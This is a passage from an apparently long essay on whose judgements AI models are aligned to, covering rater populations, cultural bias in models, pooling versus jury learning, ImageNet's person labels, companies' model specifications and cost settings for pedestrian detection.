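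The philosopher David Enoch has raised a different objection, which Ben-Moshe also discusses. We trust a watch more when we read it in good light, because the time doesn't depend on the watch and good light helps us find out what it is. A realist can likewise prefer moral judgements made under good conditions, because those conditions help us detect moral facts. But if the judges' responses *create* the moral facts, it is unclear why we should prefer the responses they have under good conditions.

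Ben-Moshe answers that we already discount some judges in ordinary life. A boy enjoys his mother's praise for a drawing until he remembers that his brother drew it. Later, he may want the opinion of someone who isn't his mother. He wants praise he deserves, and he can see that some praise is worth more without a theory of independent artistic facts. Ben-Moshe claims only that this gives the idealisation a purpose, not that it refutes realism.

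Some starting points also allow people to correct more errors than others do. Training a model to match the majority gives it no way to correct the majority's errors. A model that starts from current judgements but must consider new facts and everyone affected could at least move away from a bad starting point. Developers still have to choose where to start, but they can prefer a starting point that makes later correction easier.

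### Checking a moral discovery

Suppose a model trained in this way concludes that deleting old family photographs is a serious wrong. Nobody can yet tell with any confidence whether this is a moral discovery or a mistake. The chess grandmasters could see that AlphaZero's strange moves won games, but no similar result shows that a moral judgement is correct. Models can also go wrong in ways that people don't expect, like the models that marked down the grammar of sentences about bad deeds.

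Testing whether people come to agree with the model after hearing its reasons may show only that the model is persuasive, since Qiu and colleagues cite evidence that opinionated models can change users' beliefs. A better test would be to train a model on text from before some moral change and see whether it anticipates the change. But abolitionists were writing long before abolition, so a model could pick up the trend in their favour without understanding why slavery was wrong.

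The best reply is that many moral arguments rest partly on checkable claims. Defenders of the slave trade made factual claims about Africans, and Newton contradicted them from experience. If a model treats caging hens as cruel, researchers can study whether caged hens show signs of distress. They can also test whether changing an irrelevant detail, such as the wording, changes the model's judgement. A judgement that failed these tests would deserve little trust, and even one that passed could still be wrong, but people would then have a reason to think about it, as they would if a thoughtful stranger had raised it.

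### Living by one's own concepts

People may be entitled to keep their moral concepts even if a philosopher or a model could suggest better ones, because they build friendships, families and religions around concepts such as loyalty and modesty. If someone asked an assistant for advice about a brother and it applied its own idea of loyalty without saying so, it would be answering a different question from the one they asked.

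Ben-Moshe's theory leaves some room for moral standards to differ between societies. Adam Smith observed that the same level of spending would seem miserly in a Polish nobleman and extravagant in a citizen of Amsterdam, and he thought that a nation's manners usually suit its situation. On Ben-Moshe's reading, the universal spectator sets limits on local standards without replacing them. It rules out slavery and genocide but doesn't need to set one standard of thrift for everyone.

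The entitlement is therefore strongest where people's concepts mainly affect themselves. A slaveholder could not claim it, because his concept of property governed other people's lives. The hen is a harder case, since people disagree about how much its interests count, and the model's grouping brings up that disagreement. The model could reasonably explain why it treats the cage as cruel and leave the decision to the user. Acting on the judgement, for instance by refusing to order the eggs, would need further justification, which depends partly on who has the authority to set such rules.

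### Beauty without a body

People disagree about beauty at least as much as about morality, and similar theories apply. Kawall notes that ideal observer accounts of aesthetic properties are quite common. *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026) compares how people and models respond to photographs. In an earlier study, 511 people rated the beauty of photographs from a set of 347, reported their emotions, and marked on a picture of a body where they felt something. Abe and colleagues put similar questions to three leading models of mid-2025, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

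The models' beauty ratings followed people's closely but were higher. If *x* is the average human rating on the nine-point scale, the models' average was about 0.97*x* + 1.36, so a photograph that people rated 5 got about 6.2. A person's rating was also closer, on average, to the models' ratings than to another person's, but this would be true of anyone who always gives a typical answer, because typical answers are closer to most people's answers than those answers are to each other.

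People's and models' answers about the body were much less alike. People reported stronger sensations in the upper abdomen when they found a photograph beautiful. The models' answers mostly showed no such link, and associated beauty with weaker sensations in the hands and feet. Awe was associated with beauty in the models' ratings, but not significantly in people's.

Abe and colleagues suggest that models lack human bodies and can't learn these feelings from text, because people find inner sensations hard to describe. This is plausible, but the response format or the models' training could also explain the result. The models gave a number for each of seven body parts instead of marking a picture, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, has published training principles that favour responses which don't imply having a body. The experiment can't separate these causes. Since a model has no abdomen,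 its answer was presumably a wrong guess about what a person would feel, rather than a sign of an unfamiliar sense of beauty.

Abe and colleagues also suggest that AI systems with values unlike ours may in some respects benefit society more than systems trained on one fixed set of human values. They cite studies in which groups that used language models produced more similar ideas, and an argument that complete alignment with human taste could keep people from discovering new kinds of beauty. Their own experiment doesn't test this suggestion, and models whose ratings stay so close to the human average seem unlikely to lead people to new kinds of beauty. Still, a developer who wanted to experiment with unfamiliar values could reasonably begin with art, since people can ignore a picture they find ugly, while a hen has no way to escape treatment based on someone else's idea of kindness.

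## Whose judgements stand for "human"?

Every comparison between models and humans depends on who supplies the human answers. For example, chatbots rated photographs as more beautiful than people did, but "people" here meant the 511 participants in one earlier study.

### Who the raters are

Much of the research on vision models relies on one collection of 4.7 million odd-one-out choices, which Muttenthaler and colleagues used to make such models more human-like. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets* describes how researchers gathered the choices through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. The researchers told workers to focus on the objects in the photographs but did not say what should make one odd. They paid 10 cents for 20 choices, and a typical choice took just under three seconds.

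The researchers dropped about 15% of the choices, for instance because a worker answered too fast or gave more than three different ages. That left 12,340 workers. The section on participants gives the workers' gender and average age (about 37 among those who reported it), but not their country. The researchers acknowledge that the objects may be biased, because they represent the vocabulary of American English.

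None of these workers supplied a nearly complete representation. The 1,854 objects form about 1.7 million pairs. The average worker made about 380 choices, each involving three pairs, and so covered less than a tenth of 1% of them. The "human" distances combine many workers' judgements, so the whale's distance from the shark and its distance from the cow may come from entirely different people.

Psych-201, the collection of psychology experiments on which post-trained models were worse at predicting people, draws on a broader mix of participants. Binz and colleagues built it by inviting researchers on social media to contribute their data. The tasks range from gambling to grammar judgements, and the roughly 200,000 participants include people from several cross-cultural studies, one of which covered 11 countries. Still, the mix of people depends on which researchers saw the invitation and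 had suitable data. An average over all participants could also hide poor predictions for a small group.

The study of models that confuse morality with grammar used far fewer people. Cho and colleagues recruited two groups of 67 native English speakers through Prolific, another website for paid online studies. Each person saw half of the sentences and rated either their morality or their grammar. Native speakers are an obvious reference population for English grammar but a less obvious one for morality, since people who speak other languages also make moral judgements.

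Similarity studies often restrict participants by language. For *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, 507 native English speakers in Australia or the United States judged how similar pairs of sentences were. The 1,104 people who compared abstract nouns for *Taxonomic structure in a set of abstract concepts* had to be native English speakers, live in the United States and have finished high school. Samples can also be very small. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models* compares networks with one table of human distances between 92 images, averaged from the judgements of 16 volunteers.

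Other benchmarks reuse old psychology experiments, many of which relied on Western students. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 12 published experiments with chatbots in place of the participants. One, from 1993, is about what students believe their peers think of drinking on campus. Another is the classic 1981 study of framing effects, which used students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia.

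The researchers sensibly scored only effects that later studies of people supported, to avoid relying on a single classroom. But an effect can appear in many places and still vary in size. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. In the dictator game, the other player has to accept. People tend to offer more when the other player can refuse. The difference was about 1.6 standard deviations in the original experiment, but about 0.4 in two of the later sources. The sources may not measure exactly the same contrast, but a model that reproduced the original figure could still be exaggerating the effect for most people.

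### WEIRD people

In 2010, Joseph Henrich and others coined the term *WEIRD* (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) to describe the societies from which psychology draws most of its participants. People from these societies tend to be more individualistic than most, trust strangers more and defer less to authority, so findings about them may not hold elsewhere. The same concern applies to models, because WEIRD people wrote a disproportionate share of their training text.

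*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) measured which populations a GPT model resembled. The researchers used World Values Survey answers from 94,278 people in 65 nations, on matters such as religion, trust and family. They asked the model each of the same questions 1,000 times and calculated how closely its answers tracked the average human answers in each nation.

The model was most similar to people in the United States and Uruguay, and least similar to people in countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less the model tended to resemble its people. Across the 49 nations with a published measure of cultural distance from the United States, the correlation between that distance and the model's similarity to the nation's people was −0.70.

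Atari and colleagues tested representations as well as values, using a task much like the odd-one-out task. They gave the model 20 sets of three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and asked which two were most closely related. Hair and beard belong to the same category, while shampoo is used on hair. WEIRD people choose the pair from the same category more often than others do. So did the model, whose answers were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

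This matters for collections such as the 4.7 million choices. If the workers mostly came from WEIRD countries, a vision model trained to match them would learn to group by category, and researchers would count a preference for pairing hair with shampoo as a departure from "human" judgement. But the comparison has its own sampling problem, because almost all of the human groups took the test on a website, so poorer countries were represented by people who had internet access and chose to visit it.

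*Whose Values Prevail?*, a later study by Qi, Papyshev and colleagues, compared GPT-3.5 Instruct with people in 64 countries and territories on 47 questions from the same survey. The model again matched WEIRD populations better. The study also scored each part of "WEIRD" separately. When the researchers considered all five together, only wealth and being Western made a clear difference, and wealth mattered more. The model represented East Asia and Russia relatively well.

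Adding a sample from Japan to one from the United States therefore addresses the "Western" part of the problem but not the larger part. Neither study measures the strength of the bias in current models, because both used models now several generations old. Qi and colleagues chose theirs partly because newer ones, such as GPT-4, tended to put nearly all their probability on one answer.

### Do concepts themselves differ?

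People who disagree about religion could still have the same idea of a chair. *Billions of Sketches Reveal Hidden Cultural Variation in Human Concepts* (Pera, Martino and colleagues, 2026) looks for differences in everyday concepts by analysing 2.6 billion drawings of 344 concepts, made by players of the online game Quick, Draw! in 236 countries and territories. A player has 20 seconds to draw something, such as a fish, while a neural network tries to guess what it is.

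They used a network to place each drawing in a space where similar-looking drawings are close together, then looked for clusters. Most concepts had a few common forms rather than one, with a median of two clusters per concept. Nearly everyone draws a similar doughnut, but some people draw a whole pizza and others a slice, and drawings of phones range from landlines to several kinds of smartphone.

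The researchers then mapped the 100 countries with the most drawings by how often people drew each form. The countries fell into recognisable regions, such as South America, post-Soviet Eurasia, and Africa with the Middle East. The researchers built a second map of the same countries from a language model's estimates of what the concept words mean in each country's main language, and the regions were much fainter on it. In the median comparison, the map based on drawings agreed 32% more closely with cultural differences in the World Values Survey.

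This is good evidence that people in different places picture the same things differently, and that comparisons based on words can miss these differences. The 32% may overstate the advantage of drawings, because a measure based on each country's main language can hardly separate Mexico from Spain, which share one. Also, not every difference in drawing is clearly a difference in concept. One of the two clusters of fish drawings faces left and the other right, but that doesn't mean the people who drew them have different concepts of fish. The drawing closest to a slice of pizza was a triangle, which reflects what people can draw in 20 seconds more than what they think pizza is.

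The sample is also unbalanced, despite its size. Players in the United States made 41.3% of the drawings. The researchers inferred countries from internet addresses and had no information about the players' age, education or income. They suspect the players were better off than average, since playing requires a device, an internet connection and some spare time.

Groups within a country can also differ. In 1981, Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser asked people to sort physics problems. Beginners tended to group problems by the objects in them, such as ramps or springs. Advanced students grouped problems by the law needed to solve them, such as conservation of energy, even when one involved a ramp and the other a spring.

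Experts also disagree with each other, so researchers who use expert judgements still have to choose which experts. Douglas Medin and others reported in 1997 that different kinds of tree expert sorted trees differently. Taxonomists largely followed botanical classification, while landscapers paid more attention to what a tree is useful for. Replacing the lay group in the whale example with zoologists would likewise mean choosing one kind of expertise over another, since whalers also know a great deal about whales.

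### Official answers

Some benchmarks of human-like thinking have no reference population. Their designers decide on the right answers and count a model as human-like if it gives those answers. Ying and colleagues gave questions from nine such benchmarks to 117 people recruited through Prolific, whose responses matched the official answers only about 70% of the time. They used 30 questions from each benchmark and collected about ten responses per question. Participants moved a slider from 0 to 100 for each option, rather than picking one, and then reported how confident they were.

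Agreement varied widely between benchmarks. It was 88% for simple ethical questions, 72% for moral permissibility, and 45% for judging whether a remark is supportive, where guessing would have given 50%.

One of these remarks was "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." The official answer is "unsupportive". On average, participants rated the remark 69 out of 100 for supportiveness, though their ratings varied widely. Perhaps it sounded hostile in its original conversation, but participants saw it alone, as a model would.

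The new ratings don't prove the official answers wrong. Some of the benchmarks test reasoning about what a character in a story believes, and participants can make mistakes on those questions. A different group of 117 people might also disagree with these participants. But Ying and colleagues can at least say whose judgements they used.

### What an average hides

Most studies combine their raters' judgements into one set of numbers. This works well when people broadly agree and differ only through slips and inattention, because those errors tend to cancel out, but it works badly when people hold different views.

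Suppose half the raters are sailors and half are zoologists. The sailors put the whale at 0.1 from the shark and 0.9 from the cow, and the zoologists do the reverse.

| Pair | Sailors | Zoologists | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| whale–shark | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| whale–cow | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| shark–cow | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Averaging the raters' judgements places the whale exactly halfway between the shark and the cow, even though every rater is sure that it is much closer to one than to the other.

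The average then distorts the scores. A model that copied it would have a correlation of 1 with the "human" data, although it agreed with nobody. A model that copied the zoologists would match half of the raters exactly, but its correlation with the average would be only 0.5. Training models to raise this score would move them away from a view that many people hold and towards the average.

Pooling choices instead of distances keeps a little more information. The sailors would pick the cow as the odd one out and the zoologists would pick the shark, so the pooled data would show an even split. But the split would look the same if every rater were unsure and picked between the cow and the shark at random. Researchers can tell these cases apart by asking the same people twice, because sailors will repeat their answer and people who are guessing often won't. The THINGS researchers did something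 like this, showing 1,000 sets of three photographs twice to the same workers and also to different workers. They used the results to estimate how consistent people's choices are, but the same design could reveal where groups of workers consistently disagree.

Comparing models with individuals is harder, because each person has to judge every pair. *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Ogg, Bose and colleagues, 2024) used data from eight people who had each rated all 2,211 pairs of 67 words. Of the models tested, GPT-4o best matched the group's average, but every model matched individual people only moderately, and none varied from run to run in the way that people vary from one another. Some of the gap is expected, because one person's ratings are noisier than an average of eight. The rest could be real differences between people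 that averaging removed.

### Changing the people changes the winner

The largest test of how much the choice of people matters comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), which records who gives feedback on chatbots as well as what they prefer. The researchers recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples meant to represent the populations of the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants described their backgrounds and values, then talked with chatbots about anything they liked, something important to them, or a subject that divides their community. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and participants rated the answers on a sliding scale.

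The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than overall. A small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. People in different places also raised different subjects, which could explain some of this but not all of it, because their ratings still differed when they had asked practically the same question, such as whether God exists.

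The researchers then simulated what happens when a few people choose a model for everyone. They drew panels at random from the representative samples, let each panel choose the model it rated highest on average, and checked how much the wider population liked that model. Panels of 10 were more likely than panels of 100 to choose a model that people liked less. In the American sample, all-male panels chose worse for the population than mixed panels of the same size.

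The choices of all-white panels appeared to suit the American population as a whole slightly better than those of representative panels, but suited non-white people worse. Anyone who judged the panels only by average satisfaction would have preferred the all-white ones, because white people made up most of the sample and their ratings dominated the average.

No panel could have pleased everyone, since even the most popular model in the American sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the models on the screen. The rankings matter little now, because the models date from 2023 and the researchers told them to keep answers to about 50 words. The participants were also all English speakers who do paid tasks online. The differences between countries might well have been larger if the researchers had included people who don't speak English.

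### Matching the whole spread

A developer can try to make a model's answers vary as people's do, instead of averaging people's answers. Qi and colleagues measured this with the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average movement per answer needed to turn one set of answers into another. Suppose people rate a statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Half choose 1 and half choose 5, while a model always chooses 3. Both sets average 3, but each human answer would have to move two points to match the model's. The distance is therefore 2, or 0.5 after dividing by the largest possible distance, 4. A model that answered 1 half the time and 5 the other half would have a distance of zero.

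Current training methods don't seem to produce such models. In *Evaluating alignment of behavioral dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry (2026) gave 25 models everyday dilemmas with two possible actions, such as whether to stand one's ground in a dispute. Ten people, from a pool of 550, judged each dilemma. When all ten agreed, the largest models nearly always chose the same action. When people were almost evenly divided, every model still strongly favoured one side, and different models favoured different sides.

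Measuring how divided people are takes many more participants than finding the majority view. If a population is evenly divided on a dilemma and researchers ask ten people, there is an 11% chance that at least eight will agree. Across thousands of such dilemmas, hundreds of real disagreements would look like near-consensus. Asking 100 people about each dilemma would almost eliminate this problem, but it would cost ten times as much.

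Matching the spread also suits a simulator better than an assistant, because each user who asks an assistant for advice gets only one answer. If 70% of people would advise confronting a colleague and 30% would not, an assistant that matched them would give opposite advice to different users at random. It could describe both views instead. Lau, Low and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs*, mention this approach as *Overton pluralism*, after the term for the range of opinions that a society considers acceptable. This avoids giving random advice, but someone has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include, and it does not help a program that must either remove a comment or leave it up.

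### A separate reference for each group

A developer could also keep the sailors' table and the zoologists' table separate and report how well the model matches each. This takes little extra work when the data already exist, and it would have exposed the problem in the whale example immediately. It also lets the model use whichever grouping suits the user.

Making a model switch between groups is harder. When Qi and colleagues told their model to answer as an average person from a named country, its answers matched those of that country's people only slightly better. The bias towards rich and Western countries shrank but did not disappear. If a model has learned less about Ethiopia than about Canada, such an instruction can't supply the missing information.

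Separate references also need more people than one might expect. PRISM has 1,500 participants across 75 countries, an average of 20 per country. Dividing those 20 by gender and into three age bands leaves about three people in each group, too few to represent the young women of a country. Using one reference per country avoids this but treats everyone in the country as alike. Averaging within each country can then cause the same problem as when it put the whale between the shark and the cow.

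### A simulated jury

In 2022, Mitchell Gordon and others proposed a different solution, called *jury learning*. A model learns from data that links each answer to the person who gave it, then predicts how each of these people would judge a new case. The developer chooses what sort of people should sit on a jury, the system draws matching people from the data, and their predicted judgements determine the result.

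Suppose a forum wants to detect abusive comments, and 90% of its raters belong to group A and 10% to group B. One comment insults B. Only 20% of A would call it abusive, compared with 70% of B. Across all raters, 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 70% = 25% call it abusive, so a majority vote leaves it up. A jury of six people from each group would typically leave it up too, since on average 45% of jurors would call it abusive. With three people from A and nine from B, that average rises to 57.5%, and the forum would usually remove the comment.

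The forum has to choose a jury, so it can't avoid responsibility for the result by saying that "people" didn't mind the comment. Users can see the choice and argue with it. Pooling the votes also meant choosing a jury, one that is nine-tenths A, but nobody had to announce that choice.

The main drawback is that the jurors are predictions. These will be least reliable for people who rated few comments and for groups with few raters, who are often the people a developer wants to add. Adding personal details barely improved Binz and colleagues' predictions of individuals, so knowing someone's demographic group isn't enough to make up for missing ratings. Simulated jurors also vote without talking to each other, while real jurors may change their minds during discussion. Kirk and colleagues note that a group's discussion can lead to different conclusions from asking its members one at a time.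 Once the jury reaches its verdict, the dissenters' views have no effect unless the system also reports how the vote was split.

### A model for each person

The last option is to use each user's own judgements as the reference for their model. A sailor's assistant would then group whales with sharks, while a zoologist's would group whales with cows. PRISM gives some support for this option, since no model was the favourite of even half the American participants.

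A personal model needs a lot of data from the person it represents. Each of the eight people in Ogg and colleagues' study gave 2,211 ratings to cover 67 words, and covering the 1,854 THINGS objects in the same way would take about 1.7 million ratings per person. A developer would have to either estimate most of a user's representation from a few answers and from other people who seem similar, which would reintroduce group averages, or collect much more data about each user, which would create privacy risks.

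People can also prefer things that are bad for them. Kirk and colleagues point out that some participants wanted chatbots to seem more human, despite evidence that this can do harm. A model that always adopts its user's concepts would do so even for a user who groups vaccines with poisons.

Personal models are most useful where a choice affects only the person who makes it. If two users disagree about which paintings are alike, each can have a gallery arranged their own way. But a forum's rule on abuse or a hospital's definition of an emergency has to be the same for everybody, so somebody needs the authority to decide whose judgements count.

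## Who decides now, and who should?

The people who develop AI models and their training data already make these choices, often without seeing them as choices. They decide which categories a model will learn, recruit people to label the examples, and write the labelers' instructions. Later, a company describes how it wants the finished model to behave. All these people settle much of how the model categorizes things before users encounter it.

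### Twelve graduate students and 2,832 kinds of person

ImageNet's builders took their categories from WordNet, a hierarchy of English words, so WordNet's compilers had in effect chosen what models trained on ImageNet would learn to tell apart. Of ImageNet's 21,841 categories, 2,832 were kinds of person. The builders used search engines to find pictures for each category, and Mechanical Turk workers confirmed that the pictures fitted. In 2009, the team dropped any category whose WordNet definition marked it as offensive or a slur, but some slurs remained.

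Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) re-examined ImageNet's person categories in *Towards Fairer Datasets*. Twelve graduate students from their own department, who came from four countries, flagged 1,593 categories as unsafe. The Art Newspaper (2019) reported that 438 of these were offensive in any context, and that the other 1,155, including "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist", could offend depending on how they were used. The announcement came while *ImageNet Roulette*, an art project by Trevor Paglen and Kate Crawford, was letting people see which of these labels a model would give their own photographs.

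A photograph can't show many of the other 1,239 categories. Nobody can tell from a picture whether a person is a philanthropist. A search for "Bahamian" will tend to return distinctive pictures, such as people in traditional costume, and a model trained on them will learn to recognize the costume. The researchers asked online workers to rate from 1 to 5 how easily each category brought an image to mind. Only 158 categories scored 4 or more.

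A model can do well on a category like this without learning anything about people. In one test, a network correctly classified 89% of the photographs labelled "ancient" (a person who lived in ancient times). It could do this because many of the photographs showed ancient artefacts. The workers' ratings were also flawed. "Daughter" got a perfect 5, although a daughter looks like any other woman or girl.

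By March 2021, ImageNet (2021) had removed 2,702 of its person categories, leaving 130. The 1,000-category subset that most researchers use did not change. It has only three person categories: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

Removing "philanthropist" from a vision dataset is easy to defend because the label fails by almost any standard, but the process for choosing which labels to remove is harder to defend. Twelve students in one department judged what would offend Zen Buddhists and orphans, and the procedure didn't require them to ask anyone from either group. Yang and colleagues accepted that offensiveness is subjective and changes over time, and they planned to let visitors to the dataset's website report more categories. But visitors can only report labels they can see, and a model trained on web pictures and their captions could learn the same stereotypes without a written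 list of labels.

### Who writes the rules for chatbots?

A company chooses the people who rate its chatbot's answers, and those people also pass on their way of sorting things to the chatbot. To train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT described in 2022, OpenAI used about 40 contractors to write and rank answers. It selected them partly by how well their labels agreed with those of its researchers. This is a sensible way to find careful workers, but it also screens out careful people who disagree with the researchers.

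Companies now publish much more about their aims for AI. OpenAI has its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose changes, dozens of people have written parts of it, and staff from several departments approve the final version. Anthropic calls its equivalent a constitution. Anthropic's Amanda Askell wrote most of it, with contributions from colleagues and several Claude models. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that two of the fifteen outside contributors thanked in the document are Catholic clergy.

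The two companies differ in how much they let a model rely on its own judgement. OpenAI argues that intelligence can't settle trade-offs between values, so people need a public text to argue over. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published in October 2026, asks models to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to what people intend. But *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a passage warning against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants or what future society should choose. The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but the user decides whether to send it.

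In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic instead aims for Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent" that can handle moral uncertainty and disagreement. Mowshowitz describes the contrast as between rules of action and character. If a model did have better moral concepts than the public, it could presumably make more use of them under Anthropic's approach, though a model with worse concepts could also do more damage.

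OpenAI and Anthropic both ask their models to be honest. OpenAI makes truthfulness and objectivity defaults that a user can override only explicitly. For example, a model shouldn't slant its account of a court ruling because the user once mentioned being a Democrat. Anthropic's reason, which Mowshowitz quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, is that people will need to be able to trust what AIs tell them as AIs become more capable and influential.

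As for the public, OpenAI invites comments and credits many past changes to them. But outsiders can only comment, and employees approve the text.

### Conduct and categories

OpenAI calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation". It describes what a model should do and leaves open how training should produce that behaviour. The companies' documents govern conduct but don't set out which things a model should represent as alike. It is hard to see how they could, since a model represents millions of things.

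This leaves a large gap, because how a model applies a rule depends on how it represents the concepts in that rule. Suppose two models both follow a rule to minimise harm, and a farmer asks each for a plan that fits as many hens as possible into a shed. One model represents caging a hen as similar to kicking a dog, so it treats the request as harmful and brings up the hens' welfare. The other represents it as similar to growing wheat and draws up the plan. Both have followed the rule as they understand it, and the company that wrote it may never have considered whether it covers hens.

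Worked examples close some of the gap. The Spec includes sample requests with good and bad replies, and OpenAI tries to choose hard requests near the boundary of a rule. Mowshowitz complains that many of the newest examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they help little with difficult cases. If he is right, the examples also reveal little about the model's concepts, because different concepts can give the same answer in easy cases. For example, a sailor who counts whales as fish and a zoologist who doesn't would still agree that a cod is a fish.

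Tests of compliance have the same limitation. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that overall compliance with the Spec was 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures cover only scenarios that somebody thought to write. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave unexpectedly in a new situation.

One part of the October update does make a model's sorting visible. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example in which someone asks for help comparing job offers. The model may use priorities the person has mentioned before, such as predictable hours, if it shows these assumptions and lets the person correct them. This works for assumptions the model can put into words, but it would not have helped with the vision model that put lizards near plants.

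### A 10% chance of a pedestrian

Sometimes a single number determines how a system classifies what it sees, and nobody remembers choosing it. Suppose a car's vision system gives a dim shape by the kerb a 10% chance of being a pedestrian and a 90% chance of being road, and it must report one or the other. If the penalty is 20 for missing a person and 1 for a false alarm, the average penalty is 0.1 × 20 = 2.0 for reporting "road" and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for reporting "pedestrian", so the system should report a pedestrian.

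In general, if *M* is the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm, reporting a pedestrian is cheaper whenever the probability *p* satisfies

p > F / (F + M).

| Cost of a miss, if a false alarm costs 1 | The car reports a pedestrian when the probability is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 20 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 1% |

Whoever sets the costs therefore decides what the car reports. Most systems just report the most probable label, which implicitly sets costs too. *What Should AI See?* (Chan, Dardashti and colleagues, 2022) shows that this rule minimises the average cost only if every mistake costs the same (the first row of the table), so that running over a person is no worse than braking for a shadow. Hardly anyone believes this, yet it is the standard setting. The same group's earlier paper, *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules* (2019), concludes that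 choosing any such rule means weighing human lives against other considerations in the long run.

Changing how the car weighs possible errors changes its report but not its representation, because the network's internal activity and its 10% estimate stay the same. Other choices affect the representation itself, such as which categories the network learns and how heavily training penalises each mistake.

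This is also in some tension with honesty, because a car that reports a pedestrian when the probability is 10% is probably wrong. A chatbot can avoid this by giving the probability and letting the user decide what to do. A car has to either brake or not, so somebody has to decide beforehand how bad a missed pedestrian is compared with needless braking.

### Asking 520 people what a car should see

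Chan and colleagues asked the public to make the choice through an online survey, in which 520 people answered a total of 5,045 questions between June 2019 and November 2020. Each question showed a street scene with one thing highlighted, such as a person, and asked how bad it would be if a car mistook it for something else. Participants answered with sliders that ranged from no worse than confusing a car with a bus to a million times worse. The researchers randomly assigned participants to imagine that they were either riding in the car or outside it.

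People who imagined being outside the car rated the severity of mistaking a person for road about six times as high as those who imagined being passengers did. Women rated it about eleven times as high as men did. When the researchers shuffled the answers between men and women a million times, no shuffle produced a difference as large as the real one.

They then ran a vision network on photographs of European streets, using each group's costs. They counted a person as missed if the network labelled less than half of that person's outline correctly.

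| Who set the costs | People missed within 46.5 m (braking distance at 50 km/h) | People missed within 20.6 m (braking distance at 30 km/h) | Share of the area labelled "human" that was human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (all mistakes equal) | 745 | 90 | 88.2% |
| Imagined passengers | 534 | 77 | 85.0% |
| Imagined outsiders | 607 | 82 | 86.2% |
| Women | 599 | 81 | 86.0% |
| Men | 550 | 79 | 85.6% |

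The system found more people with any group's ratings of how bad each mistake is than with the standard setting, but it also raised a few more false alarms. Surprisingly, the groups that rated missing a person as worst missed more people than the other groups did, because only the *ratio* between ratings matters and these groups had also rated other mistakes as worse. Suppose a passenger rates a miss at 50,000 and a false alarm at 1,000. The car will report a person when the probability that one is there is above about 2%. If an outsider rates them at 300,000 and 10,000, the car will wait until the probability is above 3.2%, although the outsider rated a miss as six times worse than the passenger did.

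The participants presumably didn't want this. They rated the survey as challenging on average, and one wrote, "I struggled to empathize with an AI." They were also volunteers, probably more interested in self-driving cars than most people. The imagined outsiders saw the same view from the car as the passengers. Chan and colleagues don't recommend using the costs in real cars, which have other sensors. They suggest that future surveys show people what their answers would lead to, which seems the most useful lesson of the study. People who say how much they care about pedestrians have not yet chosen a setting, and to choose one sensibly, they need to see how many pedestrians the car would miss.

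### Developers, experts and the people in the road

Developers are the obvious candidates to make such choices, because they know the choices exist and can trace their effects. But they also have a commercial interest in the result, since a car that keeps stopping for shadows would be hard to sell. The standard setting also shows that expertise in building a system doesn't guarantee that anyone has considered its drawbacks.

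Other experts can supply facts that the choice depends on. A traffic engineer might estimate how many rear-end collisions a more cautious car would cause, which helps in deciding how much weight to give false alarms. But the engineer has no special authority on how many rear-end collisions are worth accepting to save one pedestrian. Experts can also be unrepresentative of the public on questions of value. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compared 119 AI experts with 1,100 members of the public. The experts' average rating of the value of AI that recognises and empathises with emotions was positive (13.1%), while the public's was negative (−14.8%). The public also saw much more risk in it.

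The people who bear the consequences have the strongest claim to be heard. A passenger chose to get into the car, but a pedestrian never agreed to share the road with it. Still, Chan and colleagues' results are a reason not to simply let affected people decide, because the costs set by outsiders would have protected outsiders less well than the passengers' costs did. Some of those affected, such as small children and hens, can't answer a survey, so somebody has to speak for them, and that person's judgement also needs checking.

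Public authorities can set limits for all of these groups. In 2017, a German ethics commission on automated driving ruled out programming cars to trade one victim off against another, but it allowed general programming that reduces the number of injuries. Chan and colleagues think that deciding how heavily to weigh each kind of confusion could count as such general programming, because it affects risks to people in general and singles nobody out. A later European expert group wanted the details to come from discussion with the wider public.

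### Settling it with the user

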